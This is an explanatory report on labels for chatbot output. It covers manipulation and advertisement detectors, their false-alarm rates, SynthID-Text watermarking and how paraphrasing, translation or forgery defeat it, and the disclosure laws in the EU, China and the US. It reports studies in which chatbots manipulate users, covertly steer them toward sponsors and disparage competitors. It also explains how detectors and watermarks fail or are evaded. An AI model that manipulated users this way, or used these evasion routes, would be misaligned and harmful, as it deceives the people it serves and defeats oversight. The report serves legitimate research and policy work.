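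Kong and colleagues found that language models were only moderately accurate at distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion. The best model, GPT-4.1, classified 75 per cent of the comments correctly after seeing a few examples. Labelling every comment rational would have been correct 62 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, working without examples, identified 90 per cent of the manipulative comments, but nearly half the comments it flagged were rational persuasion.

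The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Kran and colleagues ran the DarkBench prompts on 14 models and had three language models check the replies for manipulative patterns. GPT-4o found them in 48 per cent of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 43 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32 per cent. All three agreed closely with human annotators about harmful content (κ from 0.90 to 0.98), but for sycophancy κ was 0.73 with GPT-4o and 0.27 with Gemini. Gemini was also relatively lenient towards its own model family on brand bias, which is a good reason not to have a chatbot's replies labelled by a model from the same company.

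In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) placed 13 models in conversations with a simulated user and had GPT-4o score both the models' replies and their private reasoning for 15 manipulative strategies. They included the reasoning, which an outside monitor would not have, because it can reveal a strategy that the replies conceal. The scores therefore don't show how well GPT-4o would identify manipulation from the replies alone.

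Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better, but greater ability may not be enough. Srivastav and colleagues built a deliberately easy test of ten kinds of hidden agenda, including fake expertise and product promotion, in which each manipulative reply expressed its agenda openly. Conventional classifiers trained on these replies did badly when an agenda appeared in a new context, with F1 scores below 0.15 for several kinds of agenda. They also flagged harmless replies that shared words or a style with the manipulative ones. Language models acting as judges did well under controlled conditions but much worse in tests closer to real use, and neither more capable models nor reasoning models solved the problem.

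Results from real chat logs are somewhat better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to label messages according to a list of behaviours. The model agreed with the human annotators' majority label almost as well (κ = 0.566) as the annotators agreed with one another (0.613). The labels covered more than manipulation, and some concerned the user's messages. False alarms were common even for a fairly concrete category. The model marked 133 messages as showing that the user had violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 82 of them.

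### Detecting advertisements

Software is much better at finding an advertisement inside a chatbot's reply. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on replies from AI search engines, some of which contained advertisements inserted by language models. They then tested whether advertisers could escape detection by changing their style. The new advertisements were either overt or covert, and appealed to either reason or emotion. Some were generated by newer language models than those used for the training examples.

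Covert advertisements were harder to detect, especially those that gave rational reasons. A small language model called MiniLM caught 94 per cent of the original advertisements but only 63 per cent of covert, rational ones written by newer models. The rate for a random forest, a simpler method that would run easily on a phone, fell from 91 to 43 per cent. The best detector caught 99.8 per cent of the original advertisements and about 99 per cent of the hardest ones, and wrongly flagged only about 0.2 per cent of the replies without advertisements.

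The best detector classifies each word separately, so it can mark where an advertisement begins and ends. It would suit a label that highlights part of a reply, such as the sentence about Canva that a chatbot added to a teacher's cover letter. However, it is less accurate at marking these boundaries than at detecting whether a reply contains an advertisement. Its F1 score for the exact boundaries of the product name, the advertiser and the rest of the promotion was about 0.80 on the original advertisements and 0.69 on the hardest.

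Advertisements may be easier to detect than manipulation because they usually name a product and say something good about it. In this experiment, a language model also inserted each advertisement into an existing reply, which may have left traces that the detector learned to recognise. A chatbot that planned its whole reply around a sponsor might leave fewer traces. The detector would probably also miss a discouraging remark about a competitor, the kind of steering that Salvi and colleagues found in their bookselling chatbots. No detector can determine from the text alone whether someone paid for a recommendation.

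### When manipulative replies are rare

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 20 are manipulative. A detector catches 90 per cent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 18 manipulative replies, but it also flags about 20 of the 980 harmless ones. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies nearly 98 per cent of all replies correctly.

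In general, the proportion of flags that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of replies that are manipulative, *r* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it flags. When *b* is small, harmless replies are so numerous that *f* has the largest effect on this proportion. For nine out of ten flags to be correct in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.2 per cent of harmless replies.

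The table uses error rates from the experiments and again assumes that 20 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative. For the last two detectors, the 20 are conversations and advertisements instead of replies.

| Detector | Share caught | Harmless cases flagged | Correct flags per 1,000 | Wrong flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 2% | 18 | 20 |
| AI Watchdog's classifier in use | 87% | 25% | 17 | 240 |
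| Gemini 2.5 Pro on ChatbotManip | 96% | about 29% | 19 | about 290 |
| Best advertisement detector, hardest styles | 99% | 0.2% | 20 | 2 |

About two-thirds of AI Watchdog's alerts were right during the experiment, because ten of every 28 replies were designed to be manipulative. In the table, about 7 per cent of the same classifier's alerts are right. The figure for Gemini is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, since many of the conversations it wrongly flagged may have come from chatbots instructed to persuade or manipulate. Ordinary helpful conversations should be easier to recognise.

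Contro and colleagues expect that current detectors would raise too many false alarms if used to monitor large numbers of conversations. Srivastav and colleagues similarly conclude that, unless false alarms are extremely rare, auditors must either check a great many harmless replies or use a stricter detector that misses more manipulation.

The figure of 20 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true share will vary between chatbots. DarkBench's 48 per cent does not estimate the share in ordinary use, because its prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour. If a shop has told its chatbot to push certain products, half its replies might be manipulative. In that case, 98 per cent of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct. Monitors should therefore be more useful on chatbots whose operators have a known motive to steer people, and an accurate intent label could help identify those chatbots.

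Warning the user only after a second flag could also help. In an honest conversation of ten replies, the hypothetical detector has an 18 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm but only a 1.6 per cent chance of raising two or more. If a chatbot manipulates the user in four replies, the detector will flag at least two of them more than 99 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if each mistake is independent of the others, and a detector that mistakes a friendly tone for flattery will probably do so throughout the conversation. The user would also get no warning at the first manipulative reply.

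### The harm from each kind of mistake

A false alarm can put someone off good advice, especially if users trust wrong labels as readily as Horne and Nevo's participants trusted mistaken warnings on headlines. Whether a flag is worth showing depends on how likely it is to be correct. Under the harms assumed in the earlier comparison with blocking, labelling was best when that chance was between 29 and 62 per cent. A flag from the invented detector has a 48 per cent chance of being correct, so it would be worth showing. A flag from AI Watchdog's classifier has a 7 per cent chance, so it would do more harm than good unless a manipulative reply could do about ten times as much damage.

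Failing to detect a manipulative reply leaves the user unprotected, and the rarest tactics may be the most harmful to miss. In CogManip's conversations, chatbots rarely invented facts or claimed false authority, but each extra point for these strategies on the 10-point scale was associated with a fall of 0.11 to 0.13 in the simulated user's resistance, measured from 0 to 1. Tactical deception was much more common, but the associated fall was only 0.01 and not statistically significant. These results are only a rough guide to how people would react, because they are correlations and the user was another language model.

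Failing to label a manipulative reply can do further harm if people take the absence of a label as a sign that the reply is safe. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with news headlines. In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made those headlines seem less accurate. But people who saw the warnings rated the headlines without them as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings at all. A second experiment found the same pattern when people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing.

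Users can reasonably trust an unflagged reply slightly more. In the invented example, 2 per cent of all replies are manipulative, but only two of the 962 unflagged replies, or 0.2 per cent, are. However, users who overestimate the detector will trust unflagged replies too much. If it catches only 30 per cent of the manipulative replies, about 1.4 per cent of the unflagged ones are manipulative, seven times the share these users expect. Tests in which software performs well on scripted examples could encourage this mistake.

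The two experiments that labelled individual chatbot replies don't show whether the effect occurs in conversations. DISARM tagged every reply in which the chatbot had planned a tactic, so there were no missed replies to study. AI Watchdog's classifier missed some, but the main results combine them with the replies it caught. A direct test would compare how often people followed the missed replies with how often people without a monitor followed the same kind of reply. The effect could be weaker than with news, because every reply comes from the same chatbot and one alert may make people suspicious of all the others.

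In Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment, marking some true headlines as verified removed and even reversed the effect, because people no longer assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. A chatbot monitor could similarly mark the facts it has confirmed, such as Harbour's interest rate and term. Marking a whole reply "no manipulation found" would be riskier, because the user might take it as a guarantee that the reply is free of manipulation, which the detector can't establish.

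## How labels are removed, falsified or ignored

Suppose the savings chatbot's reply carries five marks. A banner around the reply and a sentence inside it both say that a machine wrote the text and that Harbour pays for the recommendation. The other three marks are signed metadata, a string of hidden characters and a watermark. The customer then sends the recommendation to a sister who has money to save.

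### From the chat window to an email

| What the customer does | Banner around the reply | Sentence inside the reply | Metadata | Hidden characters | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the text into an email | Lost | Kept | Lost | Usually kept | Kept |
| Retypes it word for word | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Translates it | Lost | Kept | Lost | Probably lost | Weak or lost |
| Sends a screenshot | Kept if it is in the picture | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept in the wording |

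Copying a chatbot's reply doesn't copy the banner, which is part of the app's screen. Metadata is also lost when someone pastes a few sentences, because it has to be stored in a file. Hidden characters are copied with the text, and Constable and Hadley note that the designers of the C2PA scheme recommend embedding them in a way that is unlikely to disrupt searches. But simple reformatting can delete these characters, and retyping the text omits them. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of the scheme's fragility and security, after which the committee recommended closer contact with C2PA.

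A screenshot may keep the banner, but it loses the metadata. Even an image with a signed record loses that record when someone screenshots or converts it, according to Daniel Miessler's *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*. The watermark in the wording remains, but someone would have to transcribe the picture to test it.

The labels are more useful to the sister than they were to the customer, because she may not know that a chatbot was involved and has never seen the app that earns the commission. Only the banner and the sentence mention Harbour's payment. The sentence is more durable because it survives every step in the table, but the customer can easily delete it, perhaps just to shorten the email.

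### How SynthID-Text marks a text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind watermark that Anthropic has adapted. The watermark picks each token, which is a word or part of a word, through a knockout tournament between candidates.

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and". The software draws four candidates for the next word according to the model's probabilities, and gets "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp". It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to give each possible word a score of 0 or 1, with new scores for each round. In the first round, "overcast" and "damp" score 1 and "grey" scores 0, so "overcast" and "damp" each beat one "grey". In the second round, "damp" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so the model writes "damp". A random draw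 settles any tie. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds.

Anyone with the key can check a text without the model by recalculating the scores for its words and averaging them. The average should be close to a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Users don't seem to notice the watermark. In a live test of about 20 million replies from Google's Gemini, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates were almost the same with and without it.

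The watermark is weaker when the next word is predictable. If the two candidates in a round are different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so it scores 1 three times in four. If they are the same word, the winner scores 1 only half the time. If *C* is the probability that the candidates are the same, the winner of the first round scores 1 with probability ½ + (1 − *C*)/4. With two equally likely words, this is 62.5 per cent. When the model is 99 per cent sure of the next word, as it might be when stating Harbour's interest rate, the figure is about 50.5 per cent, barely above chance. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so watermarks may become harder to detect as models improve.

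Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, just as a slightly weighted coin is hard to detect from a few tosses. If the bias halves, the detector needs about four times as many words. The European Union's code of practice calls for watermarks in free-form text only when it is longer than 200 tokens, very roughly 150 English words, so a company could follow the code and leave the 34-word Harbour reply unmarked.

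### What editing does to the watermark

Each score in SynthID-Text depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one word can disturb five scores. If someone replaces a proportion δ of the tokens at random, about (1 − δ)⁵ of the scores stay intact. Replacing 10 per cent of the tokens therefore leaves about 59 per cent of the scores intact. The detector can't separate the disturbed scores from the intact ones, so the disturbed scores dilute the signal, and detection needs nearly three times as much text for the same confidence.

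Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, simulated token replacement using a simplified, one-round version of the watermark. With 10 per cent of the tokens replaced, their detector confirmed the watermark in 24 per cent of marked texts of 200 tokens and 90 per cent of those of 3,200 tokens. In the remaining texts, either the evidence did not support a watermark or the result was inconclusive, as it was for about two-thirds of the short texts. A watermark with more rounds should do better on short texts, but the simulation left out paraphrasing and translation, which do more damage than scattered replacements.

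Delbianco and colleagues set up a watermark detector using unedited text, then tested it on texts with 15 per cent of the tokens replaced. It wrongly ruled out a watermark in 80 to 99.8 per cent of marked texts. A school or newspaper that received such a result might conclude that a person had written the text, so an inconclusive result would be less misleading.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text against more realistic changes, using 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each.

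| Change to the text | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Translation into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| Pasting into human text ten times as long | 99.5% | 53% |

The high detection rate in the last row is weak evidence of accuracy, because the detector also flagged more than half of the unmarked texts. The customer's email could cause the same problem if several pages of family news surrounded the chatbot's paragraph.

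The result for synonyms looks too good. If 70 per cent of the tokens had really changed, the formula above would leave only 0.2 per cent of the scores intact. Far fewer probably changed, because the software replaced only words that had synonyms and used another language model to pick the most likely word in each position, which would often have been the original.

Tamim and Khan (2026) found the watermark much more fragile in a different test. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, they had a small language model paraphrase marked texts while keeping their meaning. Of 59 paraphrases of texts in which the detector had found the SynthID watermark, 58 lost the watermark. These paraphrases came from at most six original texts, however, because the detector had found the watermark in only six of the 30 originals and gave uncertain results for the others.

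Han and colleagues' detector had recognised every unedited text, although both teams used the same open-source toolkit. Tamim and Khan fixed their threshold in advance and allowed for uncertain results, whereas Han and colleagues reported accuracy at the best threshold. Tamim and Khan's text also came from a model trained to follow instructions, which can make a model's word choices more predictable. Neither team tested Google's own system. Google DeepMind (2024) says that system's watermark withstands cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

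Larger tests also suggest that paraphrasing seriously weakens watermarks. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarking methods, in which moderate paraphrasing cut the detection rate for SynthID from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the rate for every method below 30 per cent. This can happen unintentionally, since people routinely ask one chatbot to polish what another has written.

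Newer watermarks try to mark the meaning of sentences instead of the choice of words. In *SAMark* (2026), detection of one such watermark stayed nearly constant when the researchers switched to a stronger paraphraser, while detection of SynthID fell from 23.8 to 10.4 per cent. These watermarks could make paraphrasing less of a problem, but Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that no watermark can withstand every efficient attacker who can make small changes and check that the text is still good. The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive ordinary editing.

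Even if a watermark survives when a text is passed on, it doesn't help the recipient unless she can check for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the European law but was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. However, restricting access protects people from misleading results and makes it harder to edit a text repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the watermark.

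### Machine labels on human writing

Some marks falsely attribute a person's writing to a machine. The simplest way to do this is to type "AI-generated" above someone else's work, which anyone can do. A hotel could label a critical review this way, and Kim, Lee and Park's findings on news suggest that readers would then trust the review slightly less.

Detectors also make mistakes. Tamim and Khan's detector flagged ten of 184 human-written texts (5.4 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.0 to 9.7) as AI-generated after a language model had paraphrased them. The paraphrasing model had chosen some of the words, but the detector was testing for a different model's watermark.

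If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human essays, a teacher who checks 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one innocent student. Delbianco and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to correct for repeated tests. They also recommend giving each result in a signed report that identifies the exact version of the detector and how its makers calibrated it, which would give the student something specific to challenge.

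Forgery is harder to deal with because the detector is working as intended. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, describes attacks that put a watermark's signal into human text so that it appears to come from a particular model. It also reports Pang and colleagues' finding that watermarks that are harder to remove are easier to forge. This is partly because a mark that survives small edits survives even those that change the meaning. If someone adds "not" to a long, watermarked answer about a medicine, the text may still test as the chatbot's work even though the chatbot said the opposite.

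Signed metadata doesn't have this weakness, because the signature no longer matches if the content is changed, but the metadata is easy to remove. A publisher could use both signed metadata and a watermark, but if only the watermark remains, it can't establish who wrote a particular sentence or who approved the final version.

### Intent labels that are false or missing

A watermark is at least some evidence of machine origin, but nothing in the words of the Harbour reply proves or disproves that the company receives a commission. If the company adds "We receive no payment for this recommendation", the reader cannot check whether that is true.

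An intent label can also mislead without being false. "We may work with selected partners" is true of the savings app, but it suggests a looser arrangement than a payment for every account opened. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr avoided this problem by quoting their instructions to the chatbot. A company could copy that format but leave out the instruction that reveals its intent to persuade.

Leaving the label out is easier still. Most companies that build chatbots connect to the model through an API (a programming interface) and design their own screens instead of using the model provider's app. According to the United Nations University (UNU), Anthropic marks text from its new models both in its own products and through the API. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI instead lets API customers opt in to watermarking. In either case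 the provider can mark the text's origin, but the company deploying the chatbot controls the screen where an intent label would appear.

A deployer that downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, doesn't depend on a provider. It controls how the model picks each word, so it can omit the watermark and every other label. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks are difficult to enforce on such models. This matters most for covert political campaigns, whose operators have the strongest reason to avoid watermarks and other labels.

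Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's proposal for binding, audited disclosure would help with companies that regulators can identify and fine. An auditor could compare the savings app's label with its system prompt and its contract with Harbour. Since a company can change a prompt in seconds, the auditor would also need a dated record of every version. This record could be modelled on the signed reports that Delbianco and colleagues propose for watermark detectors. Each conversation could carry a code that identifies the prompt in use at the time without revealing it to the public.

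The penalty would have to reflect how often audits succeed. Suppose hiding the commission earns the app an extra £1 million, and an auditor has a 5 per cent chance of finding out. Disclosing it is more profitable only if the penalty is above £20 million. If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, a penalty above £2 million is enough. A small company might be unable to pay the larger fine, so better records could deter it more than a higher maximum penalty would.

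Model providers could do some of the checking, because their API customers' system prompts pass through their servers. They could use software to scan the prompts for instructions to promote a product or conceal a goal, and require a matching label when it finds one. The scan would miss commissions that the prompt doesn't mention, and it wouldn't cover downloaded models. Companies might also object to the scanning, because their prompts can contain trade secrets.

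Audits wouldn't reach an anonymous group running a downloaded model in another country. If only honest companies labelled their chatbots, users might even assume that an unlabelled one was neutral, much as people in Pennycook, Bear and colleagues' experiments gave more credit to headlines without warnings. A rule requiring every chatbot to state its purpose, including "no one pays for recommendations here", would make a missing label look suspicious. Dishonest operators could copy that reassuring sentence, so the statement would need a link to a register that the operator couldn't edit.

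### Labels that people stop noticing

Users may ignore a label even when it is accurate, intact and easy to see. The best evidence comes from computer security, where Anderson and colleagues studied this problem in 2016. People who repeatedly see the same warning become habituated, meaning they respond to it less and less. In their review of this research, Poonsiriwong and colleagues also mention banner blindness, web users' tendency to overlook anything with the shape and position of a banner, which they associate with advertising. A notice fixed above a chat window has both problems because it never changes and looks like a banner.

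Nearly everyone who saw the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered it afterwards, but they had seen it during a single short conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could see the same words hundreds of times a year.

Varying a warning's appearance can slow habituation but doesn't prevent it. In an invented example, an intent label halves persuasion the first time and loses a tenth of its remaining effect with each further exposure. After 20 more exposures, it would reduce persuasion by only 6 per cent. If varied colours and layouts cut the loss to a twentieth, the reduction would still be 18 per cent at that point, but it would fall to about 2 per cent after 60. Slowing the decline may therefore be worthwhile for an occasional shopper but make little difference to a daily user.

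Variation also makes a label harder to learn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept the signals from AI Watchdog's cartoon dog the same so that users would recognise a bark at once. They chose a dog partly to avoid banner blindness, and they cite research suggesting that cute designs attract attention to warnings. A label could keep one symbol constant and vary the wording beside it, ideally with details of the current reply.

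Timing affects whether people use a warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which messages that interrupted a task competed with it for attention, and people tended to disregard them. Far fewer did so when the same message appeared at a less demanding moment. In a chat, a customer is more likely to heed an alert that appears after they have read a recommendation and before they open the account than one that appears while they are typing a question about tax.

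Designers can also make a warning harder to skip. Some security interfaces briefly block a risky action, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that this made people more likely to make an informed decision. In their own experiment, however, an alert that forced people to write a response did no better than one they could dismiss. A short delay before an irreversible step, such as transferring £5,000, may be easier to justify than a compulsory question after every flagged reply.

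Showing fewer labels is probably the most direct remedy, since people stop noticing what they see often. The savings app could display Harbour's commission only when the chatbot recommends an account or discusses a competitor, and leave it off a reply explaining compound interest. The deployer would then have to decide which replies count, which would give it another opportunity to leave the label out.

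Even a well-timed label that people read may fail if they can't act on it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on security behaviour which found that awareness is not enough without the motivation and ability to act. A customer who learns of the commission at eleven at night, halfway through the application, may well carry on. A link beside the label to an independent table of savings rates would give them an easy alternative.

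## Labels required by law and used in products

Most laws on chatbot labels deal only with machine origin. European Union rules require the savings app to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. The app must also disclose Harbour's commission, but under an older consumer law that doesn't mention chatbots. Laws written specifically to reveal a purpose or a sponsor are narrower, covering, for example, political advertising in the EU and mental-health chatbots in Utah.

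### Machine origin in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, no later than the start of the interaction. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, so the company behind the savings app would probably count as one even if it rents its model from another company.

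The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe what form the notice should take, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. A banner, a spoken statement or the chatbot's opening message can be enough. Providers can't rely on a sentence in the terms and conditions, a watermark that users can't see or a vague reference to an "assistant". The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about it.

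The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission interprets this narrowly. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the public doesn't if its users include children or people with cognitive disabilities who might not realise that it is an AI. Most users already know they are talking to an AI, but if 1 per cent of a service's 100 million users didn't, the notice would inform a million people. An experiment that measures the notice's average effect on persuasion could easily miss a benefit to such a small share of users.

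One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including AI companions, conversations with users in distress, and advice about money, law or health. The savings app might therefore have to tell its customers several times that it is a machine, but Article 50 does not require it to mention Harbour's payments.

The guidelines also require AI agents to disclose whom they are acting for. If a customer's agent negotiates with a bank clerk, it should tell the clerk that it is an AI and that it represents the customer. This disclosure identifies whom the agent represents, but not everyone with a financial interest in the outcome. An agent that opened savings accounts could truthfully say that it represented the customer without mentioning a commission on the accounts. Article 50 itself mentions only that people are interacting with an AI, so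 a court might also reject the extra requirement.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

### Marks that software can read

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The delay didn't apply to the notice in the chat window.

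The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Files that can hold metadata need both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Companies that sign the code must provide free detection tools, but they may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until the technology becomes more reliable. This restriction is in tension with the Commission's guidelines, under which people who may encounter AI-generated content should have a way to detect it. The customer's sister, who received the savings recommendation by email, might be unable to check it herself.

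She also has no right to a visible label from the customer, because the Act's duties don't cover people using AI for purely personal purposes. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A campaign could therefore publish chatbot-written articles without a label if it had a genuine review process. Outputs such as source code, corrected grammar and AI translations of a text also need no machine-readable mark, but summaries and substantial rewrites do.

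According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026, and 103 had signed the part on marking and detection. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI or DeepSeek. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* that the code doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. A company's signature therefore doesn't show whether its chatbot gives users that notice.

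### China's visible and hidden labels

China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under measures that its internet regulator issued with three other government bodies. For text, the visible label can be a notice or symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. In a chat, it can instead appear in the interface around the text. The hidden label goes into a file's metadata, where it identifies the content as AI-generated and gives details of the service that produced it.

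The Chinese measures do more than the European rules to keep labels attached once content leaves the chatbot. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels. If a platform finds one, it adds a visible notice that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared the content, it marks the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously removing, forging or concealing labels.

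Users can still get content without a visible label if they ask. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. The record would help an investigator trace a text that someone later passed off as human writing, but not the person reading it. The labels don't disclose why anyone produced the content or who paid for it.

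### Companion chatbots in the United States

In the United States, most new rules on chatbot disclosure come from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 bills on chatbots in 37 states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws on companion chatbots that twelve states have passed. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

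All twelve laws require some form of notice that the user is talking to an AI. New York requires one at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours during the conversation. California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Washington's law will require companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, a rule that several other states apply only to conversations with minors.

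Users see a three-hour reminder only if they talk for that long without stopping. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for twenty minutes a day could see the opening notice every day for a year and never see a timed reminder. They may be just as attached to the chatbot as someone who talks to it for four hours at a time.

Eleven of the twelve laws, all but Hawaii's, make exceptions for chatbots that businesses use for purposes such as customer service, so they are unlikely to cover a shop's sales chatbot. Ten of the laws include extra protections for minors, such as measures against emotional manipulation or against rewards that encourage longer use. These protections require companies to change how the chatbot behaves, not just add a notice.

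### Laws about purpose and sponsorship

An earlier California law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an online account that runs almost entirely without human action. Anyone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

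Whether the law applies depends on the operator's purpose, but the disclosure it requires is a provenance label. A bot that pretended to be a satisfied Harbour customer could break the law, but the savings chatbot, which everyone knows is a machine, could conceal its commission without breaking it. Proving a violation also requires evidence of the operator's intent, and outsiders would rarely have access to the operator's system prompt or internal messages.

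The EU's Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to requiring an intent label. A political advertisement must be labelled as one and identify its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. Where relevant, the label must also name the election, referendum or law the advertisement concerns and disclose that the sponsor targeted it at particular people. A fuller notice gives details such as how much the sponsor paid.

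The regulation covers messages spread "by any means", including a party's in-house campaigning, so it could apply to a chatbot that canvasses for a party. Unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent label, the label it requires doesn't have to disclose the chatbot's instructions. This omission could matter, because the chatbot in their study persuaded even a control group that had read that a campaign was promoting the policy. But the control group didn't see a named sponsor, and people might have been more resistant if they had known that a party they disliked was behind the chatbot.

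Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots contains the most direct rule on advertising in a conversation. If such a chatbot advertises a particular product or service, it must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product. The company also may not use what the user types to decide which product to advertise or how to present it. The chatbot should therefore not advertise a sleeping aid to someone because they mentioned insomnia, even if it labels the advertisement. This second rule addresses a risk that disclosure doesn't remove, which is that the chatbot could adapt its sales pitch to the user's worries.

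General consumer law covers many of the chatbots that these rules leave out. Under the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers by hiding the commercial intent of a practice if that intent isn't apparent from the context and hiding it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The European Commission confirms that the directive still applies alongside Article 50. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff issued guidance in 2023, without creating a new law, that people should know when a chatbot steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship.

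Applied to the Harbour reply, the rules have rather different results.

| Rule | What it requires people to learn | Would it reveal Harbour's commission? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | They are interacting with an AI; software can detect AI-generated content | No |
| China's labelling measures | An AI generated the content | No |
| US companion-chatbot laws | They are not talking to a human | No, and most exclude business chatbots |
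| California's 2018 bot law | The account is a bot, if hiding this would help deceive a buyer or voter | No |
| EU political advertising rules | The message is a political advertisement, and who sponsors it | No, because the reply isn't political |
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law | A recommendation is an advertisement, and who has an agreement to promote it | It would if the law covered savings advice |
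| EU consumer law | The practice has a commercial purpose, if this isn't already apparent | Probably |

The last two rules can require a label on the Harbour recommendation, but neither clearly requires one on an unfair remark about Northgate, the competitor that pays nothing. Salvi and colleagues found that this kind of discouragement was closely associated with sales of sponsored books. No rule in the table requires a tactic label.

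### Labels and banned manipulation

The AI Act separately prohibits some manipulation, and a label doesn't make a prohibited practice legal. *Recital 137*, as published by the European Commission, states that meeting the transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that using a system, or its output, is lawful.

The prohibition in Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that makes significant harm reasonably likely. A companion provision covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or social or economic situation, according to Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

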